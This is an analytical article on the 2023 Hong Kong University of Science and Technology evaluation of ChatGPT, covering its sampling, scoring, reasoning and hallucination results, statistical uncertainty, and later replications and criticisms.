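# The HKUST Evaluation of ChatGPT by Bang and Colleagues (2023)

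## ChatGPT in early 2023 and how the tests were set up

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. On 8 February 2023, thirteen researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology posted *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023), one of the first broad tests of ChatGPT by anyone outside OpenAI. They gave it small samples from 23 public datasets, covering eight common language tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions, and added a drawing test of their own. They also examined how well it reasoned, how it made things up, and whether users could get better answers by asking again. They concluded that it was "an unreliable reasoner". All the tests used the text-only web version of ChatGPT from December 2022, which could not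 search the web.

### What the public knew about ChatGPT

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the week after the launch, reports that OpenAI then trained that model on conversations, using much the same method as for InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions.

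TechTalks' *What to (not) expect from OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Human annotators wrote sample conversations, including both the user's prompts and the model's replies, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model by training it further on these examples. The fine-tuned model then produced several replies to each new prompt, and a person ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Its scores served as the reward in a last round of training by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had not disclosed the full details, and outsiders could not tell how much human labour the process had involved.

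A million people signed up for ChatGPT within about a week of its launch. Many of them posted what they found, and their findings varied widely. Bang and colleagues list reports of failures in elementary mathematics and common sense, fluent statements with no basis in fact, and doubtful coverage of languages other than English. OpenAI conceded in its launch post that its models usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous question instead of asking, and that they sometimes complied with harmful instructions. It did not publish any benchmark results, which are scores on a fixed set of questions with known answers and would have let others compare ChatGPT with earlier systems. Outsiders also had no programming interface for sending questions in bulk, so they had to use the public web page.

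The model behind that web page changed over time. On 15 December 2022 OpenAI released a version that it said was less likely to refuse to answer. A forum's copy of the announcement, *ChatGPT Dec 15 update*, adds that OpenAI was testing a daily message cap on some users and that the on-screen label "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" identified the release. Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023) lists the next two releases, of 9 January and 30 January 2023. OpenAI advertised both as more factual, and the second as also better at mathematics.

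The Hong Kong team tested the December release. The introduction to the final version of their paper dates it to 15 December 2022. The limitations section and an appendix give the year as 2019, evidently a slip, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT almost three years after that date. If the release notes are complete, the tested release was current for about 25 days, and OpenAI had replaced it twice before the paper appeared. OpenAI promised that both replacements would bring gains in areas where the paper reports weaknesses.

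### The team and the two versions of the paper

The thirteen authors worked at the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE). Yejin Bang, the first author, and Pascale Fung, the last, led the work. The first version of the paper is dated 8 February 2023. The team later revised it, moving much of the detail into appendices and adding results for GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. They presented the revised paper in Bali in November 2023, at the joint meeting of the International Joint Conference on Natural Language Processing and the Asia-Pacific chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (IJCNLP-AACL). It appears on pages 675 to 718 of the proceedings.

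### From test set to score

Nearly all the tests were zero-shot, meaning ChatGPT received an instruction and the test item, with no solved examples and no training on that task. Most people use a chatbot this way. It is also a harder test than a fine-tuned model faces, because that model has already been trained on hundreds or thousands of examples of the same task.

The team drew between 30 and 200 items from the public test set of each task. They typed each item into the ChatGPT web page once, with a short instruction. For a dialogue, the instruction was "Summarize the above dialogue"; for a translation, they asked what the sentence was in the target language. They chose the web page partly so that ordinary readers could repeat the tests, and they released code for extracting the samples, but critics later objected that they had not reported all their prompts. Even with the same items,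 anyone repeating the tests after 9 January would have been using a different release.

The samples were small next to the test sets from which they came:

| Dataset | What ChatGPT had to do | Items in the test set | Items tried | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a news article | 11,490 | 50 | ROUGE-1 |
| FLoRes-200 | Translate a sentence into or out of English | 1,012 per language | 30 per language, 12 languages | ChrF++; native speakers for six languages |
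| NusaX | Tell whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral | 400 | 50 per language, 4 languages | Automatic |
| EntailmentBank | Draw a conclusion from stated facts | 340 | 30 | By hand |
| CLUTRR | Work out a family relationship from a story | 1,146 | 30 | By hand |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question that needs two separate facts | 7,405 | 30 | By hand |
| COVID-Social | Judge claims that journalists had checked | 340 | 50 | By hand |

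A program scored ChatGPT's summaries and translations by comparing them with reference texts written by people. For summaries, ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary shares with the reference. Suppose the reference has six words and the summary has ten, of which five match. The summary then contains 5/6 of the reference's words, and 5/10 of its own words match. The two fractions are usually combined by taking their harmonic mean, which here is 62.5%. A summary can therefore lose points for padding or for a good paraphrase, even when nothing in it is wrong. ChrF++ scores translations in a similar way, but it compares short sequences of characters as well as words, so it gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending.

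The researchers read ChatGPT's answers to the reasoning questions themselves, because it tended to reply with a short passage where the dataset expected a word or two. They also checked the explanations it gave. For translation, one native speaker each of Chinese, French, Indonesian, Korean, Javanese and Sundanese decided whether each translation was correct, so the count for each language depends on how strict that person was.

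Hand scoring also required decisions about what to count. On COVID-Social, ChatGPT declined to judge 20 of the 50 claims. Bang and colleagues left these out and report 22 correct out of 30, or 73.3%. Out of all 50 claims, the figure would be 44%. Either figure is defensible, depending on whether a refusal counts as a failure, but a reader who sees only the 73.3% will think the sample was larger and ChatGPT refused less often than was the case.

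Two parts of the evaluation needed a longer exchange. ChatGPT could not produce pictures, so the team asked it to describe a national flag and then draw it in SVG, a code that browsers display as an image. They then asked it to correct its errors one at a time, over at most two further rounds. They did this for 50 flags and graded each drawing from A (no errors) to E (four or more). The team also measured the gain from follow-up prompts in the same conversation, which they called interactivity, by asking ChatGPT to shorten summaries it had just written and to revise its own translations.

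### Where the comparison figures came from

The paper's broadest finding is that ChatGPT beat the best earlier zero-shot result on 9 of the 13 measures for which the team had one. The team took the other systems' scores from earlier papers rather than running those systems itself. Those scores were based on the full test sets, but the team tested ChatGPT only on samples.

On CNN/DailyMail, ChatGPT scored 35.29 on 50 articles, while InstructGPT scored 35.27 on the full set. This counts as one of ChatGPT's nine wins, but a different sample of 50 articles could easily have reversed the result.

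The comparison for EntailmentBank is even looser, because the earlier scores are listed with a reference to ARC, the larger collection from which EntailmentBank took its questions. For Pep-3k, a test of whether events such as "man swallow paintball" are plausible, the table lists ChatGPT's 93.3 and an earlier model's 67.0 under the heading AUC, but the two figures measure different things. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen plausible event above a randomly chosen implausible one. ChatGPT's 93.3 is the percentage of questions it answered correctly, 28 out of 30.

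### What 30 items can establish

Most of the reasoning scores are based on 30 items each, and the tables give no margin of error. If the 30 items are a random sample of the test set, readers can easily calculate a 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of full-test scores compatible with the result. Over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the full-test score.

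The simplest formula breaks down for small samples with high scores: for 28 out of 30 it gives an upper limit of 102%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the share of correct answers, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 28 out of 30 this gives a midpoint of 88.4% and a margin of 9.7 points on either side. Applied to three of the reasoning tests, the formula gives these ranges:

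| Test | Correct | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 28/30 | 93% | 79–98% |
| CLUTRR | 13/30 | 43% | 27–61% |
| HotpotQA | 8/30 | 27% | 14–44% |

Samples of this size can establish large differences. The ranges for EntailmentBank and CLUTRR are far apart, so ChatGPT did do better on EntailmentBank, whatever the reason. On CLUTRR, it also fell well short of the best fine-tuned model, which had scored 95%.

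Smaller differences are less certain. The gap between CLUTRR and HotpotQA could be chance. So could ChatGPT's reported lead over the best fine-tuned model on EntailmentBank, 93.3% to 86.5%, because 86.5% is well inside ChatGPT's range. The best earlier zero-shot score on CLUTRR, 28.6%, is just inside the range too, so ChatGPT's win there, one of the nine, is likely but not certain. Larger samples narrow the range slowly. For a score near 50%, the margin is about 17 points either way with 30 items, 13 with 50 and 7 with 200.

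The intervals assume that the test items were drawn at random, and the paper is unclear about whether they all were. Bang and colleagues write that they sampled at random for the dialogue summaries and for one of the conversation tests. Their limitations section mentions "hand-picking tasks", which may mean only that they chose the datasets, or may mean that they chose the items too. If they picked items by hand, the intervals no longer hold. The true uncertainty would be wider by an amount that nobody can calculate, and the scores could be too high or too low, depending on whether the chosen items were easier or harder than the rest.

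Each question was run only once, and ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. This does little extra harm to the average score, because the interval already treats each answer as one draw among many possible ones. It matters more for individual items, since a wrong answer that the paper prints as an example shows that ChatGPT could fail on that question, not that it usually did. A second run of the same 30 items would also have shown how much a score varies by chance, which would help in judging whether a better prompt caused a rise.

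### The claim to be first

In the final version, Bang and colleagues write that theirs is, to the best of their knowledge, "the first published benchmark of ChatGPT from a third party". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with two earlier third-party tests they cite, though each covered only one ability. Frieder and colleagues had tested ChatGPT's mathematics with 728 prompts, drawn from public datasets and questions of their own, and Jiao and colleagues had compared its translations with those of commercial products.

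The Hong Kong paper has one serious rival as the first broad evaluation of ChatGPT. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT zero-shot on 20 datasets in seven categories of task. Both papers first appeared online in February 2023, and Qin, Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that it was not yet known whether ChatGPT could handle many language tasks zero-shot. The Hong Kong paper came out at a conference in November 2023, a month before theirs. It is fairest to call the two papers simultaneous and credit Bang and colleagues with the wider range, since they also tested low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training, such as Javanese), drawing and follow-up prompts.

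Qin and colleagues, however, had the advantage in sample size, using between 56 and 3,453 items per dataset. With their largest sample, the margin of error for a score near 50% is under two percentage points. They also cleared the conversation before every question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

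## The February 2023 results on reasoning and hallucination

Bang and colleagues sorted their reasoning questions into ten categories. ChatGPT answered at least 80% of the questions correctly in six categories and fewer than half in the other four. No category's score was close to 63.41%, the average that the final version of the paper gives for all ten.

The scores below come from the final version. "Plain" and "prompted" are two wordings of the same bAbI questions, and the last column pools every question in the category.

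| Category | What the questions require | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical | Seeing how one string of letters changes and changing another in the same way | Letter-string analogies 30/30 | 100% |
| Commonsense | Everyday knowledge, such as whether a knife can chop a rock | Pep-3k 28/30; CommonsenseQA 27/30; PIQA 25/30 | 89% |
| Abductive | Picking the likelier explanation of what happened | αNLI 26/30 | 87% |
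| Temporal | Judging how long events last and how they relate in time | TimeDial 26/30 | 87% |
| Deductive | Drawing a conclusion that must be true if the stated facts are | EntailmentBank 28/30; bAbI task 15: plain 19/30, prompted 28/30 | 83% |
| Causal | Identifying the right cause or effect | e-CARE 24/30 | 80% |
| Spatial | Working out where one thing is relative to another | SpartQA 28/64; StepGame 26/60, plus 33/60 on extra questions | 47% |
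| Mathematical | Solving mathematics problems | MATH 13/30 (elsewhere in the paper, 7/30) | 43% |
| Inductive | Going beyond the stated facts to a likely pattern | CLUTRR 13/30; bAbI task 16: plain 0/30, prompted 20/30 | 37% |
| Multi-hop | Combining two separate facts | HotpotQA 8/30 | 27% |

The order of the categories partly reflects the format of the tests. Questions in αNLI, PIQA and Pep-3k offer two answers, so guessing would score about 15 out of 30. Most HotpotQA questions have no answer options, so guessing would rarely succeed. HotpotQA also comes with documents that contain the necessary facts, but the team does not mention giving them to ChatGPT when describing the test. If ChatGPT worked from memory, some of its 22 wrong answers may reflect a missing fact rather than a failure to combine two facts.

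ChatGPT could also have scored higher by recalling facts instead of reasoning from the ones given. One EntailmentBank item states that Earth is a planet in the Milky Way and then asks which object is a planet in the Milky Way. Anyone who knows some astronomy can answer without the stated facts, and Bang and colleagues concede that ChatGPT may have drawn on what it already knew.

### Directions, diagonals and clock positions

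The team looked more closely at the spatial errors. StepGame consists of short stories that a program builds from sentence templates, with each sentence placing one object relative to another. With a single sentence to interpret, ChatGPT answered 19 of 30 questions correctly. With nine sentences to combine, it managed 7 of 30. The team then tried 60 more single-sentence questions, 20 for each of three ways of describing a position:

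| Description | Example | ChatGPT's answer | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain direction | D is under K. Where is K relative to D? | Above | Above | 17/20 |
| Diagonal | W is to the lower left of I. Where is I relative to W? | Lower left | Upper right | 11/20 |
| Clock position | G is at Y's 6 o'clock. Where is Y relative to G? | Right | Above | 5/20 |

The gap between plain directions and clock positions is too wide to be due to chance, even with only 20 questions on each. The correct answer to every clock question was left, right, above or below, so guessing among these four at random would also have scored about 5 out of 20. The weakness with diagonals is less certain. In the example, ChatGPT repeated the stated direction instead of giving its opposite, which is a different mistake from misunderstanding a diagonal.

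Faults in the dataset may account for some of the errors. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 14 of StepGame's 214 sentence templates do not express the relation recorded in the answer key. One template places the second object to the right of the first, but the key reverses them. In the version of the dataset without distracting sentences, 7.64% of the single-sentence test questions and 51.5% of the nine-sentence ones contain a faulty sentence. A typical sample of 30 would include about two faulty questions at the easy level and fifteen at the hard level, so the score of 7/30 may understate ChatGPT's ability to combine directions. The result for clock positions is less likely to be affected, because the only faulty template that mentions a clock describes a diagonal.

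### The colour of a swan

ChatGPT's lowest score was 0/30, on the plain version of bAbI task 16, a test of simple induction. In one item, Bernhard and Brian are swans, Julius and Lily are lions, and Greg is a frog. Brian and Julius are yellow, Lily is green and Greg is grey. Asked what colour Bernhard is, ChatGPT replied that the information did not specify it. The expected answer was yellow, because Brian, the other swan, is yellow. ChatGPT gave the same kind of reply to most of the inductive questions.

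The team then reworded the prompt, asking ChatGPT to "do a reasonable inference" using inductive reasoning. This time it answered yellow, and its score on the 30 questions rose from 0 to 20. A similar prompt for deduction raised the score on bAbI task 15 from 19 to 28. Bang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was "a lazy reasoner that suffers more with induction". On this reading, it could draw the conclusions but often did not unless explicitly prompted to.

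On the swan question, though, ChatGPT's first answer was logically correct, because one yellow swan does not make all swans yellow. The item even includes two lions of different colours, which refutes the idea that animals of one kind always share a colour. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) solves bAbI questions with logic programs, which derive only what follows from given facts and rules. Its program for task 16 has to include an extra rule, that an animal has the colour of any other animal of its kind, because the story alone does not determine Bernhard's colour.

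Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), who introduced bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, expected systems to learn this convention from practice. They supplied training questions with every task and intended them to contain any common sense that the test required. A model trained on a thousand such questions can learn that the expected answer is the colour of another swan. ChatGPT took the test zero-shot, without seeing any of them.

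Even the convention does not always determine the answer. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, found that about 6% of the task 16 items allow more than one answer, and that the key does not always follow the majority of the facts. *Selection-Inference* (2022), a paper on making language models reason in explicit steps, gives an example in which two rhinos are white, a third is green, and the question asks for the colour of a fourth.

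The score of 20/30 after rewording is also hard to interpret. The paper's printed prompt for task 16 includes the sentence "The most recent fact is the correct fact", which is missing from the prompt for deduction. The team presumably added it to resolve items with conflicting colours. In the swan item, however, the most recent fact is that Brian is yellow, so the sentence gives away the expected answer. Readers can't tell from the paper how much of the improvement came from this hint and how much from the request for a reasonable inference.

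Other tests better support the claim that ChatGPT is a lazy reasoner. One item in bAbI task 15 states that sheep are afraid of mice and that Winona is a sheep, then asks what Winona is afraid of. These facts determine the answer, yet ChatGPT missed 11 of 30 questions of this type until the prompt told it to reason. On the nine-sentence StepGame questions, it replied about 43% of the time that the description did not specify the answer, although the description normally does.

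When ChatGPT received the bare question in the induction test, it reported only what the facts established and did not guess. A more helpful reply would have been that the story does not give Bernhard's colour, but that yellow is a fair guess because the only other swan is yellow. GPT-4 also scored 0/30 with the plain wording, so the zero probably reflects how the models interpreted the question more than a lack of ability.

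This weakens the paper's finding that ChatGPT was better at deduction than at induction. The remaining evidence is the gap between EntailmentBank (28/30) and CLUTRR (13/30), but these tests differ in more than the type of reasoning. In one CLUTRR question, Donald is Jason's grandson and Russell is Donald's brother. Asked how Russell is related to Jason, ChatGPT wrongly answered that Russell was Jason's brother. Answering correctly takes ordinary knowledge of families rather than the discovery of a new pattern.

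### How the average came to 63.41%

The final version's average is 402 correct answers out of 634. The total includes every reasoning question in the paper, with the 60 extra StepGame questions and both wordings of the two bAbI tests, so the same 60 bAbI questions count twice. Spatial questions make up 184 of the 634, or 29%, while a category with a single test of 30 questions makes up less than 5%.

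Other ways of averaging the same scores give different results:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| All questions pooled, as in the final version (402/634) | 63.4% |
| The same, with mathematics at 7/30 (396/634) | 62.5% |
| The same as the first row, without the plain version of bAbI task 16 (402/604) | 66.6% |
| Equal weight for each of the ten categories | 68.0% |
| Equal weight, with only the plain bAbI scores | 66.0% |
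| Equal weight, with only the prompted bAbI scores | 70.8% |

The first version of the paper gave an average of 64.33% on 600 questions, which matches the total of 386 correct answers in its results table. The team later changed only one score, replacing a SpartQA result of 12/30 with one of 28/64, which lowered the average to 63.41%.

Both versions give inconsistent scores for mathematics, with 7/30 (23.33%) in the discussion of the test and 13/30 in the table of all the reasoning results. Both averages use the higher figure.

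Bang and colleagues inferred from ChatGPT's average accuracy that it was an unreliable reasoner. The average means only that ChatGPT got a little more than a third of this particular mix of questions wrong, by the team's marking, and almost nobody asks that mix. For someone who needs help with everyday common sense, the relevant accuracy is closer to 89%, and for someone who describes positions by clock face, it is 25%.

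The individual scores show that ChatGPT was "unreliable" in the sense that its success on one kind of question was a poor guide to its success on another. It solved all 30 letter-string puzzles but could not say which way 6 o'clock pointed. Rewording the prompt also raised the number of correct deduction answers by 9. The team ran each question only once, so it did not test whether ChatGPT was also unreliable in the sense of giving different answers to the same question.

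### Two types of hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces statements that have no basis in its source or in fact. Bang and colleagues distinguish two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text or the prompt. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source or prompt neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true or false.

ChatGPT's drawing of the Mexican flag contained an intrinsic hallucination. The model first correctly described the flag as three vertical bands of green, white and red, but then contradicted this description by writing code that drew three horizontal bands.

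In a test of booking dialogues, a customer asked ChatGPT about the travel time, price and departure time of trains from Norwich to Cambridge. Bang and colleagues had given ChatGPT the departure times but no prices or travel times. It replied that the journey took about an hour and a half and cost between £10 and £30. These figures were extrinsic hallucinations, meaning claims that the supplied information neither supported nor contradicted. A customer using a real booking service would have had no way of knowing that ChatGPT had made them up.

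An extrinsic hallucination can also be accurate. One news article mentioned a deal between Iran and "Britain and five other countries". ChatGPT's summary named all six as the P5+1: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Russia and Germany. The names were right, but they came from ChatGPT's training, not from the article. This is a fault only if the reader wants a summary of the article alone.

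The team did not apply the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination consistently. In another CLUTRR question, Jason has a wife, Gabrielle, and a daughter, Alma. ChatGPT described Alma as Gabrielle's stepdaughter, but the expected answer was "daughter". The paper's table of examples classes this error as intrinsic, while the text discusses it as extrinsic. It is extrinsic by the team's definitions, because nothing in the story rules out a stepdaughter. The expected answer is also a guess, because the story does not establish that Gabrielle is Alma's mother.

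Bang and colleagues report frequent extrinsic hallucinations but hardly any intrinsic ones, and none of the latter in ChatGPT's summaries. They connect the extrinsic ones with ChatGPT's reliance on its memory, since it had no access to an outside source of knowledge. That is plausible, but they give no counts for either type, and part of the imbalance comes from the definitions. A plain question comes with no source text, so a false answer has little to contradict and usually counts as extrinsic. For example, when the team asked where people smoke more than in Russia, ChatGPT listed ten places with percentages to one decimal place. Some were wrong by World Bank figures, and the list included Serbia, Montenegro, and "Serbia and Montenegro" as three entries.

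The paper comes closest to measuring extrinsic content with FeQA, a score that rates how faithful a reply is to its source. The team applied it to 50 conversation turns for which ChatGPT had been given background facts. ChatGPT scored 15.03, while a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, scored 26.54. The team attributed the low score to knowledge that ChatGPT had added from memory. Such additions can be true, as when it called *Despicable Me 2* an animated film, so the score does not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong.

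### What the factual tests measured

The paper bases its claim that hallucinations were frequent on the examples, the FeQA score and tests of factual accuracy. It does not report an overall hallucination rate, which would have required the team to check every statement in a representative set of answers and count those that were false or unsupported.

TruthfulQA, one of these tests, consists of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. ChatGPT answered 23 of the 65 sampled questions untruthfully, or 35.38%. (The text of the final version gives the sample as 66, but the percentage fits only 65.) The team took one question of each type from every subcategory, so the sample covers many subjects. The result does not show how often ChatGPT was wrong in ordinary use, because the test's makers looked for questions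 that would mislead.

In the two COVID-19 tests, ChatGPT had to judge other people's claims, which is a different skill from keeping its own statements accurate. It judged 46 of 50 scientific claims correctly, including myths such as the claim that drinking bleach prevents infection. The best earlier fine-tuned model had scored 74.7%. Bang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's training data included information about COVID-19 and the earlier models' data did not, so its higher score may not be due to better reasoning.

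ChatGPT scored 22 out of 30 on the social claims, some of which were political, but this score leaves out the 20 claims it refused to judge. It typically replied that it did not have enough information, and it did so more often when the claim was false. The score therefore covers a smaller share of the false claims than of the true ones, which makes it a poor estimate of how well ChatGPT would have done had it judged every claim.

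The team excluded a COVID-19 question from the score when ChatGPT replied that it lacked the information to judge the claim, but marked a swan question wrong when ChatGPT replied that the story did not give the animal's colour. Under the COVID-19 rule, most of the 30 plain induction questions would also have been excluded, and the score of 0/30 would have been based on the few that remained.

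## Later tests, the revised paper and the position in 2026

During 2023 several research teams ran much larger tests of ChatGPT than Bang and colleagues could run by hand. These tests confirmed that it could attempt almost any language task but that specialised models usually did better. They also found it better at mathematics than the February paper had suggested, and they cast doubt on some of that paper's scores.

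### Larger tests in 2023

Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, automated the prompting and analysed more than 49,000 responses on 25 tasks. For each task they took the best existing model and expressed ChatGPT's shortfall as a share of that model's score:

loss = 100% × (best model's score − ChatGPT's score) / best model's score

ChatGPT fell short on all 25 tasks, with an average loss of 25.5%. Much of this came from eight tasks about emotion, such as predicting what feelings a comment evokes, and without them the average loss was 12.8%. Bang and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT beat fine-tuned models on four datasets. The results do not contradict each other, because the two teams used different datasets, but such wins were evidently rare.

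Kocoń and colleagues also ran one test twice, which the Hong Kong team had not done. The test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell only from 56.5% to 55.4% after a week. An average from a single run therefore seems fairly reliable. The same test included 300 questions that the passages do not answer, and ChatGPT answered 224 of them anyway. It had usually replied that the information was missing when asked about the colour of a swan, so how often it admitted a gap clearly depended on the kind of question.

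In the largest of these evaluations, *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) analysed 255,000 responses on 140 tasks. They too found that fine-tuned models generally did better than ChatGPT, with exceptions such as translation between French and German. ChatGPT was very weak in languages with little training text. Translating from English into Kazakh, it scored 3.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 15.5 for the best fine-tuned system. In *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on seven tasks in 37 languages and found it worse than earlier models. Bang and colleagues had also reported weak results in low-resource languages, and these larger tests support them.

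Bang and colleagues concluded from 30 questions that ChatGPT lacked mathematical reasoning. Laskar and colleagues later called its mathematics very strong, because they compared it with other language models of the time. ChatGPT solved 87.7% of the school word problems in the GSM8K dataset, against 58.0% for Google's PaLM, which was given solved examples. On a dataset called MATH it scored 34.1%, just above a Google model fine-tuned for mathematics. Bang and colleagues also called their dataset MATH, but they cited a 2019 collection by Saxton and colleagues, while Laskar and colleagues used a 2021 collection by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the two MATH scores are not comparable.

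On common sense, by contrast, a later test produced a lower score. ChatGPT had originally answered 25 of 30 questions (83%) correctly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, with a 95% interval of 66% to 93%. Laskar and colleagues report 62.1%, where guessing would give about 50%. They may have used a different release and different prompts, but the original score now looks too high.

The two teams got almost the same results on news summaries, with ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 scores at 35.96 and 35.29, both far below those of the best fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuned models' February lead on ROUGE did not match readers' preferences. When Laskar and colleagues asked people to compare 100 of ChatGPT's summaries with those of a fine-tuned model, they preferred ChatGPT's 78% of the time on one news dataset and 92% on another.

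The Hong Kong team raised ChatGPT's ROUGE score on dialogue summaries by about 8 points with the follow-up prompt "Please make the summary shorter". Laskar and colleagues put a word limit in the first prompt instead and gained 2.2 points on the same dataset and 4.8 on another, although ChatGPT exceeded the limit 73.5% of the time. At least some of the improvement from follow-up prompts therefore comes from brevity and doesn't require a second turn.

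In the final version of their paper, Bang and colleagues argue that OpenAI's updates should not affect their results much, since most of them concerned safety. Laskar and colleagues gave eleven tasks to both the release of 15 December 2022 and the later model that OpenAI offered to programmers. When the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the December release scored 24.7 points higher on average. On arithmetic questions that redefined the plus sign as a digit, it scored 86% and the later model scored 22%. When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average gap fell to 3.2 points. The December release's scores are therefore a poor guide to how other releases perform, particularly on questions that ask only for an answer.

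### The missing prompts

The main published complaint about the method came in May 2023 from López Espejel, Ettifouri and colleagues at a company research laboratory in Paris. They objected in *GPT-3.5, GPT-4, or BARD?* that the Hong Kong team had given too little detail about its protocol and prompts. They could find the team's reasoning prompts for only three datasets: the two bAbI tasks and Pep-3k, the test of plausible events.

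They therefore drew their own 30 questions from each of eleven datasets and wrote their own prompts where they had none to copy. They tested GPT-3.5 (the model behind the free ChatGPT), GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard, and published their questions. The table compares their scores with those of Bang and colleagues, who ran their own tests of GPT-4 in October 2023. All scores are out of 30.

| Test | ChatGPT, Bang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, López Espejel and colleagues | GPT-4, Bang and colleagues | GPT-4, López Espejel and colleagues | Bard, López Espejel and colleagues |
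|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 15 (deduction), plain | 19 | 28 | 17 | 27 | 25 |
| bAbI 15, prompted | 28 | 26 | 26 | 30 | 25 |
| EntailmentBank | 28 | 25 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| bAbI 16 (induction), plain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| bAbI 16, prompted | 20 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| CLUTRR | 13 | 2 | 28 | 11 | 7 |
| αNLI | 26 | 19 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| CommonsenseQA | 27 | 21 | 28 | 25 | 20 |
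| PIQA | 25 | 24 | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| Pep-3k | 28 | 15 | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| e-CARE | 24 | 14 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| HotpotQA | 8 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 20 |

Some of the disagreements are far too large to be due to chance. On CLUTRR, the test of family relationships, GPT-4 got 28 questions right for one team and 11 for the other. On Pep-3k, GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing with the same prompt wording that ChatGPT had scored 28 with. The teams used different questions, OpenAI may have changed the models in between, and the marking may have differed. For CLUTRR, the prompts are another possible cause, and nobody can separate their effect from the rest without the Hong Kong team's wording, which is the best argument for the complaint.

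The answer keys also add some noise. One key lists "clown catch baboon" and "dog ride cat" as plausible events. All three models labelled the first implausible, and both GPT models rejected the second because dogs are usually larger than cats.

The failure on plain induction questions recurred in both GPT models but not in Bard. The new test also reduces the doubt about the "most recent fact" hint in the Hong Kong team's reworded prompt. The wording that López Espejel and colleagues print lacks the hint, yet GPT-3.5's score still rose from 1 to 14. The request for a reasonable inference evidently accounted for much of the improvement. However, not every correct answer came from the stated facts alone. GPT-3.5 concluded that a frog called Lily was green partly because frogs usually are.

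The deduction results fit less well with the description of ChatGPT as a lazy reasoner. In tests by López Espejel and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 28 without a request to reason and 26 with one, so the request did not help. GPT-4 did improve with prompting in both teams' tests, but one of its errors had a different cause. When told that wolves are afraid of mice, it rejected the premise because wolves are predators.

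López Espejel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the documents containing the facts needed to answer the HotpotQA questions. It answered 16 correctly, twice ChatGPT's original score. This fits the suspicion that the original test measured ChatGPT's memory as well as its ability to combine facts.

### What the released code reproduces

The Hong Kong team published code and wrote in the final version of the paper that it can help others to "replicate the exact same evaluation". The code's README, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation Datasets for ChatGPT* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023), gives a narrower description, in which the code extracts the test questions from 23 public datasets, some of which the user must first download. The README does not mention prompts, ChatGPT's answers or the marking.

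The code therefore resolves the objection about samples, which López Espejel and colleagues still described as unavailable in September 2023, but does little to resolve the one about prompts. The paper's appendices include the prompts for several tasks, including summarising, translating and drawing flags, but not for every reasoning test. Someone with the same questions would still have to guess the missing prompts, repeat the human marking and use the December 2022 release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI soon replaced.

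### The November 2023 revision and GPT-4

The revised paper slightly lowered the average reasoning score and made a larger correction to the results for booking dialogues. ChatGPT's inform rate, a measure of how often its replies gave customers the information they needed, fell from 83.0% to 71.1%. The best fine-tuned system had reached 95.7%, so the correction strengthens the original conclusion that specialised systems handled such dialogues better. It is unclear how the team calculated ChatGPT's two rates, because the reported sample was 50 dialogue turns and neither rate corresponds to a whole number out of 50.

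The revision's main addition was a test of GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface on 27 October 2023. GPT-4's clearest gains over ChatGPT in reasoning were on CLUTRR, where it scored 28 out of 30 against ChatGPT's 13, and on StepGame's single-sentence questions about position, where it scored 29 against 19. The 95% intervals for the two models do not overlap in either case. On StepGame's nine-sentence questions GPT-4 scored only 10, against ChatGPT's 7, but even a perfect reasoner would probably lose marks because of the faulty questions at that level.

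The rise in mathematics from 13 to 21 is less certain. The paper also gives ChatGPT's score as 7, and if that is correct, the improvement is beyond doubt. The rise on HotpotQA from 8 to 12 could easily be chance. OpenAI and its competitors have since released far stronger models, so these figures show a change within 2023 and can't be used to judge how well models reason in 2026.

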